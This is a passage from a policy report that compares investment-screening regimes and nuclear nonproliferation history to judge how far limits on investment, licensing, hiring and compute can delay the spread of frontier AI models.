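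Neither Britain nor the EU has an outbound program like the American one. In January 2025 the Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology, going back to 2021, but it did not propose a ban.

### The regimes compared by deal type

| Deal | US inbound (CFIUS) | US outbound, as proposed | China | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
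| Minority stake, no special rights | Not covered | Banned for AI developers in listed countries; public shares exempt | American money in leading labs reportedly needs clearance | Approval above 25% in sensitive sectors | Varies by country |
| Minority stake with a board seat or technical information | Can review in sensitive businesses | Banned | Same as above | Can call in if it brings influence | Varies by country |
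| Acquisition | Can review and block | Banned | Can review and reverse | Approval needed in sensitive sectors | Varies by country |
| Joint venture or research lab abroad | Seldom covered | Banned if it develops AI in a listed country, with exceptions for existing operations | Rules on outbound investment, experts and training | Can call in transfers of assets | Monitoring recommended |
| License without shares | Seldom covered | Not covered in most cases | Export controls | Can call in | Not covered by investment rules |
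| Hiring a team | Not covered | Not covered | Restrictions on sending experts abroad | Not covered | Not covered |

The American rules are strictest when an investor buys shares. Of the six parts of capability, CFIUS mainly protects know-how, and the outbound program mainly restricts money and the advice that comes with it. Neither was designed to control compute, weights or people when no one buys a stake.

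### Licenses, hiring and cloud access

A license to frontier weights was worth 6.5 months in the earlier calculation, sixteen times as much as a strategic stake with quarterly meetings. Yet CFIUS can review the stake, and it usually can't review the license unless the licensee also acquires a business. This division dates from the 2018 reform. Under pressure from business, Congress weakened or dropped proposals on outbound transactions and strengthened export controls instead, according to the Congressional Research Service. An American lab's license to a foreign company therefore falls to the export control lists, with the uncertainty about model weights described above.

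Money can also reach a Chinese lab through a license. *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (Liu, 2026) reports that the October proposal would exempt the licensing deals through which large drug companies obtain Chinese medicines. If the same holds for AI, an American software company could pay Moonshot $500 million for rights to a model, while a fund that paid $500,000 for shares in Moonshot would break the law. The license fee could buy a thousand times as much compute. There are reasons to treat the two deals differently, since the license would bring the lab less advice and fewer contacts and would give the American company a useful model, but these reasons have little to do with how many chips the lab can afford.

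**Hiring** escapes investment screening almost entirely. CFIUS generally has no power over a foreign company that starts a new business in the United States instead of buying one. So it couldn't review the foreign company in the earlier example, which hires 30 researchers in San Francisco and licenses their old lab's model, unless officials decided that the combination amounted to buying the business. Export controls apply to listed technology that the researchers disclose, but not to their general skill.

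The outbound program exempts shares that employees receive as pay. An American researcher can therefore join a Chinese lab and take part of their salary in its stock, although an American investor cannot buy the same stock before the lab goes public. The exemption is sensible for an office worker at a multinational. But when an employee knows how a frontier lab trains its models, taking the job matters far more to the spread of capabilities than owning the shares.

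**Cloud access** is a purchase, so investment rules do not apply to it. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips and Anthropic's refusal to serve companies with Chinese majority owners cover part of the gap, but Anthropic's limit is a private policy that other labs need not copy. A foreign investor with 30 percent of a software company could still use that company's account to collect outputs for distillation.

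### Relocated companies and public shares

When a company moves, it can become unclear whose rules cover it, as happened with Manus. The proposed control test would settle most such cases on the American side, because the rules would cover a company in Singapore run by Chinese founders. It would not settle cases where the founders take another citizenship or hand the management to someone else while their engineers stay in China. The wider definition of a principal place of business might cover such a company, if investors can find out where its engineers work.

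Under the current rules, an American can invest up to $2 million in a foreign fund as a passive partner, or more if the fund agrees by contract not to use the money for banned deals. That promise may change little because it is easy to keep. A fund with $100 million that wants to put $10 million into a Chinese lab can use its Asian partners' money for the lab and the American's for something else.

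Public shares are the largest gap in screening by value. The exception for listed securities lets Americans buy stock in a Chinese AI company on an exchange, as long as they get only the ordinary rights of a small shareholder. Zhipu and MiniMax, two leading Chinese labs, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The exception is complicated enough that the Treasury published further guidance on it in December 2025, which Sidley's *Treasury Clarifies Outbound Investment Regulations with New FAQs on Publicly Traded Securities* (2026) summarizes.

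A person who buys a few thousand shares from another shareholder gives the company neither money nor advice, which is the argument for the exception. But heavy demand raises the share price, and the company can then raise more money by issuing new shares. The Congressional Research Service asks whether exempting passive investment lets Americans contribute to Chinese technology with military uses. That depends on what the company buys. If a listed lab can spend the money on chips, the earlier estimates suggest that doubling its compute could raise its pace by as much as 41 percent, more than an observer seat could. If export controls keep the chips out of reach, the money will mostly pay for salaries and older hardware.

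## Whether limits on investment can slow the spread of frontier models

Even a screening law without gaps can delay a follower only by the time that the blocked deals would have saved it, which is days for most minority stakes. Some people want much longer delays and propose treating frontier models like nuclear technology. Governments have tried to contain nuclear technology for 80 years, so there is a record of what such controls achieve and how much foreign ownership matters.

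### Proposals modeled on nuclear controls

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the best-known proposal. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They expect the great powers to hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance. Nonproliferation has a narrower purpose in their strategy, which is to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorist groups and small pariah states. They propose three kinds of control:

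- **Compute security** tracks advanced chips the way governments track enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license that names the chips and the recipient, and inspectors would compare the chips in a data center with its declared inventory. A chip could also estimate its own location from signal delays, to within tens to hundreds of kilometers, and shut down in the wrong country.
- **Information security** protects model weights and research ideas through staff vetting and strict limits on access. Countries would also agree not to publish the weights of models that match expert virologists.
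- **AI security** covers the models that the public can use. Developers would train them to refuse dangerous requests and check the identity of customers who need risky capabilities.

None of these controls limits investment. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider it implausible to keep secrets from a rival superpower. They say doing so could take years of extreme effort, and that removing Chinese nationals, who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, would drive talent abroad. Their argument therefore gives little support to a rule meant to delay a Chinese lab by a few weeks.

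The US government came closest to a nuclear-style system in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes controls on chips and model weights, and security requirements for storing advanced chips. Licensing would have applied worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), these would have been the first export controls on model weights. The weight controls covered only closed models, since a license requirement can't restrict access to a file that anyone can download.

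The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the framework. It said the framework would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The Commerce Department at first replaced it with only a policy statement and guidance on chips, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

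The formal repeal took another 18 months. The November 2026 rule on remote access removed most of the framework, including the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. It also requires data centers to get a license to serve Chinese companies once the service reaches 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure of chip speed. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, enough to hold almost 40 copies of Kimi K3 but far too few to train a frontier model. The United States has thus dropped its export control on model weights while tightening control of access to computing power.

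### How centrifuge designs left a joint venture

Germany, the Netherlands and Britain founded Urenco, a joint venture to develop gas centrifuges, under the Treaty of Almelo at the start of the 1970s. Gas centrifuges, which are among the most sensitive nuclear technologies, spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need.

The designs were already secret. Burr writes in *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* that Washington and the three countries reached an understanding on classification in 1960. The treaty also required all three governments to agree before a citizen of another country could see restricted information, according to *Part 1* (2021), the opening post of an online history of the case.

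Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, saw it without that agreement. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that was a subcontractor for Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, and he returned many times with his employers' consent, although he had no clearance to go there (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). His job involved documents classified up to secret, and he stayed until 1975.

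According to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on the history of nuclear power, a secret Dutch report established by July 1979 that Khan had been in a position to copy the 4M, then an extremely advanced centrifuge. The version the government published said investigators could not prove he had deliberately taken or passed on secrets, but that Pakistan had plausibly obtained them through him (Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*). In 2004 Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran.

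Accounts differ on how much warning the Dutch had. The Carnegie Endowment says intelligence officers began watching Khan soon after he started his job, because he asked about work unrelated to it, but *Part 1* finds no grounds for suspicion before 1975.

Pakistan owned no part of Urenco, so a ban on foreign shareholders would not have stopped Khan. The treaty already had a rule that should have stopped him, but nobody applied it at the subcontractor where he worked. The equivalent weak point in AI is a contractor with access to the weights or training code, such as a data supplier's engineer or a cloud provider's technician.

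In *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) judged that the planned sale of Urenco's shares was unlikely to increase the risk of proliferation, because the British, Dutch and German governments were responsible for protecting the centrifuge technology whoever held the shares. Urenco's owners had separated share ownership from control of the technology under a treaty, which few AI companies can claim to have done.

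Turning the designs into a weapon also took a long time. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) reports that Pakistan probably assembled its first bomb in 1990, 15 years after Khan left FDO. Pakistan needed experienced people as well as stolen documents. In the meantime China supplied enriched uranium, a bomb design and enrichment technology, and its technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working.

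### Whether foreign help speeds up weapons programs

Kroenig tested whether help from other states makes a country more likely to get the bomb. He counted only "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with designing or building weapons, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or help with building plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Twelve countries received it, starting with China in 1958. His model covers 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. In simplified form:

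h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(β × A + controls)

Here h is the risk that a country acquires nuclear weapons in year t, h₀ is the baseline risk, and A is 1 if the country has received sensitive assistance. The controls include wealth, industrial capacity, rivalries and alliances. Kroenig's estimate of β is 2.093, so assistance multiplies the risk by e^2.093, or 8.1, an increase of 711 percent. Among countries that already had weapons programs, it raises the risk by 338 percent. When he compared recipients with the most similar countries that received no help, the increase was more than 1,200 percent.

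These large effects are estimated from very few cases. Of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons in the period, only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive help. For countries with weapons programs, the true factor could be anywhere from 1.1 to 17, given the standard error. Suppliers may also have helped the countries that were most determined to succeed, and no control variable captures determination well. Industrial capacity raised the risk about thirtyfold, much more than assistance did, so absorptive capacity mattered here too.

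An increase in yearly risk can be roughly converted into years saved. If the risk stayed constant, a 4.4-fold increase would cut an expected wait of 20 years to about four and a half. Israel's history is consistent with a change on that scale. It had a small research reactor in 1958 and assembled its first weapon in 1967, after France built it a larger reactor and a plutonium plant and gave it a weapon design. NEI Magazine reports that some analysts think German scientists sped up the Soviet program by as much as five to ten years.

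Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argues that ordinary civilian nuclear help is also dangerous. Across more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000, he found that recipients were more likely to start and complete weapons programs, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists raised the risk. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a civilian reactor supplied by Canada (Fuhrmann, *Guest Post*). If AI works the same way, a government should worry about chip sales and staff training that today's contracts treat as harmless.

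Miller (2017) disagrees in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. In his data, countries with an operating power reactor had a 0.17 percent chance of starting a weapons program each year, compared with 0.25 percent for countries without one. The 0.17 percent comes from a single case, Argentina. When he also counted reactors under construction, the result reversed, to 0.51 percent for countries with reactors and 0.20 percent for those without, but that difference almost disappeared once he controlled for wealth and industry.

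Miller argues that a nuclear power program also restrains the country that has it. Foreign suppliers and inspectors make a secret weapons program easier to detect, and a country that depends on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions. Miller and Fuhrmann disagree partly because they count different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a reactor.

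Together, the studies make a stronger case against transferring weapons-related technology than against commercial ties. That favors rules aimed at what a deal transfers. But even good rules become less effective over time. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, finds that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Technology controls delayed the spread of nuclear weapons, and much of the later restraint was political. Most countries that could build the weapons have chosen not to, which Kemp attributes to their economic ties, their security ties and the stigma attached to the bomb.

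### Where the nuclear parallel fails

The clearest difference between model weights and uranium is that weights can be copied, so one stolen file can supply everyone. Chips are more like uranium because they are physical, scarce and hard to make.

Nuclear weapons technology ages slowly. Kemp wrote that it had "remained static" for half a century, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Khan could therefore still sell centrifuge technology more than ten years after he left FDO. Someone who steals a frontier model today has about seven months before a freely downloadable model matches it. The theft does less lasting damage to the owner's lead, but a control that prevents it also delays the spread of the technology by much less than nuclear secrecy did.

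Private companies own frontier models, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. Three governments also back the uranium enrichment company Urenco. AI companies need foreign customers, data centers and sometimes shareholders to fund and build their next models. A government that classified the weights would cut off much of the income that keeps its companies ahead.

Lastly, withholding a general-purpose model from a country immediately deprives its civilians of benefits, including in hospitals and factories, whereas going without nuclear weapons does not.

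### What a few months are worth

A delay is valuable only if someone uses the extra time, and software security is the clearest example. Open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability, so defenders who get early access to a strong closed model have about that long to fix the flaws it finds before anyone can download a similar model. If the number of unpatched machines halves every two months, the estimated 12-day delay from blocking a strategic stake that comes with technical meetings would leave 13 percent fewer machines exposed. The 6.5 months at stake in a license to frontier weights would leave 89 percent fewer.

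That calculation applies only if the follower would have used the capability for attacks or published it. A foreign bank that licenses the weights and guards them well does not reduce the time defenders have. Who holds the weights and how well they guard them can therefore matter more than the number of months.

Government testing takes weeks, so even 12 extra days could help testers. But they can get the same time by testing a model before its release, which doesn't require limits on investment.

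Diplomats gain the least from a longer lag. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took years to negotiate before it opened for signature in 1968, and it did not take effect until 1970. If limits on investment lengthen the lag from seven months to ten, defenders get three more months with every new model, but negotiators gain only three months in total, even after five years.

The frontier companies benefit more reliably, because they can charge for a capability until a free model matches it. Their home government gets a temporary military advantage. Defenders in the follower country lose, because they also have to wait for better tools for finding flaws in their own software.

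A longer American lead over China could be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a superpower that fears being dominated to sabotage its rival's AI project. If they are right, a policy that pushes China much further behind raises the chance of an attack on American data centers, while keeping weapons-capable models from terrorists does not. Others would answer that a small lead encourages racing and leaves no time for caution. No evidence settles this, because no state is known to have attacked a rival's frontier AI project.

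### Four policies compared

The delays below use the earlier estimates and assume a seven-month lag.

| Policy | Delay for the follower | Capital lost | Effect on allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban equity | None for a passive stake, about 12 days for a strategic one; more if the follower loses money for chips | All foreign money in the companies covered | Shuts out friendly investors as well |
| Ban only the rights that carry technology | About 12 days for a strategic stake; 6.5 months if the ban covers licenses to weights | Little | Little |
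| Attach security terms | A lower chance of a leak | Little, apart from the cost of compliance | Can bind partners to common rules |
| Control compute and weights | About three months for a lab that loses its overseas data centers; 6.5 months for a blocked license | Sales of chips and cloud services | Allies may need licenses too |

Banning equity investment is the simplest policy to enforce, because officials need to know only who owns the shares. A ban also prevents a passive investor from gaining more rights after the investment is reviewed.

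The harm from limiting investment depends on whether the money is coming in or going out. Suppose a ban removes foreign investors who pay for 10 percent of an American lab's compute, and nobody replaces them. Under Parrack's rough square-root relationship between compute and research speed, the lab would slow by 5 percent and lose 0.6 months of progress a year. Banning a strategic stake protects only 0.4 months of the lead, so a ban on inbound money can shrink the lead it is meant to protect. A lab with many willing investors would lose less.

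The ban on outbound investment probably causes close to zero delay today, because Chinese investors have so far replaced much of the American money and Beijing already restricts what its leading labs accept. The delay could grow if funding in China became scarce. The same arithmetic favors the ban in that case, since a Chinese lab that lost 10 percent of its compute would fall behind by 0.6 months a year.

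**Banning only the investor rights that transfer technology** blocks technical meetings, board seats and research licenses but lets the money through. For an ordinary minority stake, this delays the spread of frontier models nearly as much as an equity ban, at a fraction of the cost. The nuclear evidence also supports this approach, since the effects Kroenig finds come from sensitive technology, and Miller finds no clear effect from ordinary power programs.

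Limiting investors' access to technical information takes more supervision than banning equity stakes, because informal briefings would undo the limits, as they did with the rules at FDO. An outside auditor who can read visitor logs and access records would help. The policy also has to cover licenses sold without shares, which are the largest item on the list.

Security terms suit deals with countries that a government wants as partners. Shared ownership can bind those countries to common rules, as it did at Urenco, where each of the three governments gained a say over access to the designs. Neither Germany nor the Netherlands built nuclear weapons. Under its agreement with Microsoft, the Emirati company G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems. If Miller is right about dependence, a partner that relies on imported chips and closed models also has a strong reason to keep its promises.

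Urenco is only part of the reason Germany and the Netherlands did not build nuclear weapons. Both also had American nuclear protection, and Kroenig finds that allies of nuclear powers are less likely to build their own weapons. A treaty partner can still supply other countries, as Germany did when it began helping Brazil with uranium enrichment and plutonium extraction in 1979.

A supplier's leverage lasts only while its partner has no good alternative. CNAS (2026) reports that the United States is losing its ability to use civilian nuclear sales to prevent proliferation. In AI, a Gulf state can already download Chinese models and may be able to buy Chinese chips. Security terms should therefore include an immediate penalty, such as a halt to chip deliveries, and should cover subcontractors by name.

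If the terms cut the chance that frontier weights leak from 2 percent to 1 percent, they save only two days on average but halve the risk of a 6.5-month loss.

Controlling compute and weights directly delays the spread of frontier models the most, because a developer trying to catch up needs chips whether its know-how came from an investor, a published paper or a recruit. This policy is also the closest to what Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

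Controls on compute started late. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026), which is more than the one gigawatt of data centers that Humain and its partners hope to build by 2030. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese labs may train their models at home and run them for customers overseas.

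Such limits are also expensive. Within 16 days of the November rule, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled. Singapore, Brazil and three other countries now face license requirements for advanced chips, and complaints from partner countries helped bring down the Diffusion Framework. If those countries turn to Chinese suppliers, the United States will lose customers and the ability to set security terms.

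A control on weights would burden companies much less, since American labs have announced few licenses that let a foreign company hold a frontier model's weights. Yet the United States removed its export category for weights in the same rule that tightened control of chips. General restrictions on sanctioned buyers and military uses still apply, but a lab may now need no government approval to license weights to a company in a friendly country. Restoring a narrow version of the category for closed frontier models would let officials examine a buyer's security before the weights are sent. In 2024 Microsoft raised the possibility of sending weights to the United Arab Emirates, and the restored rule should cover deals like that.
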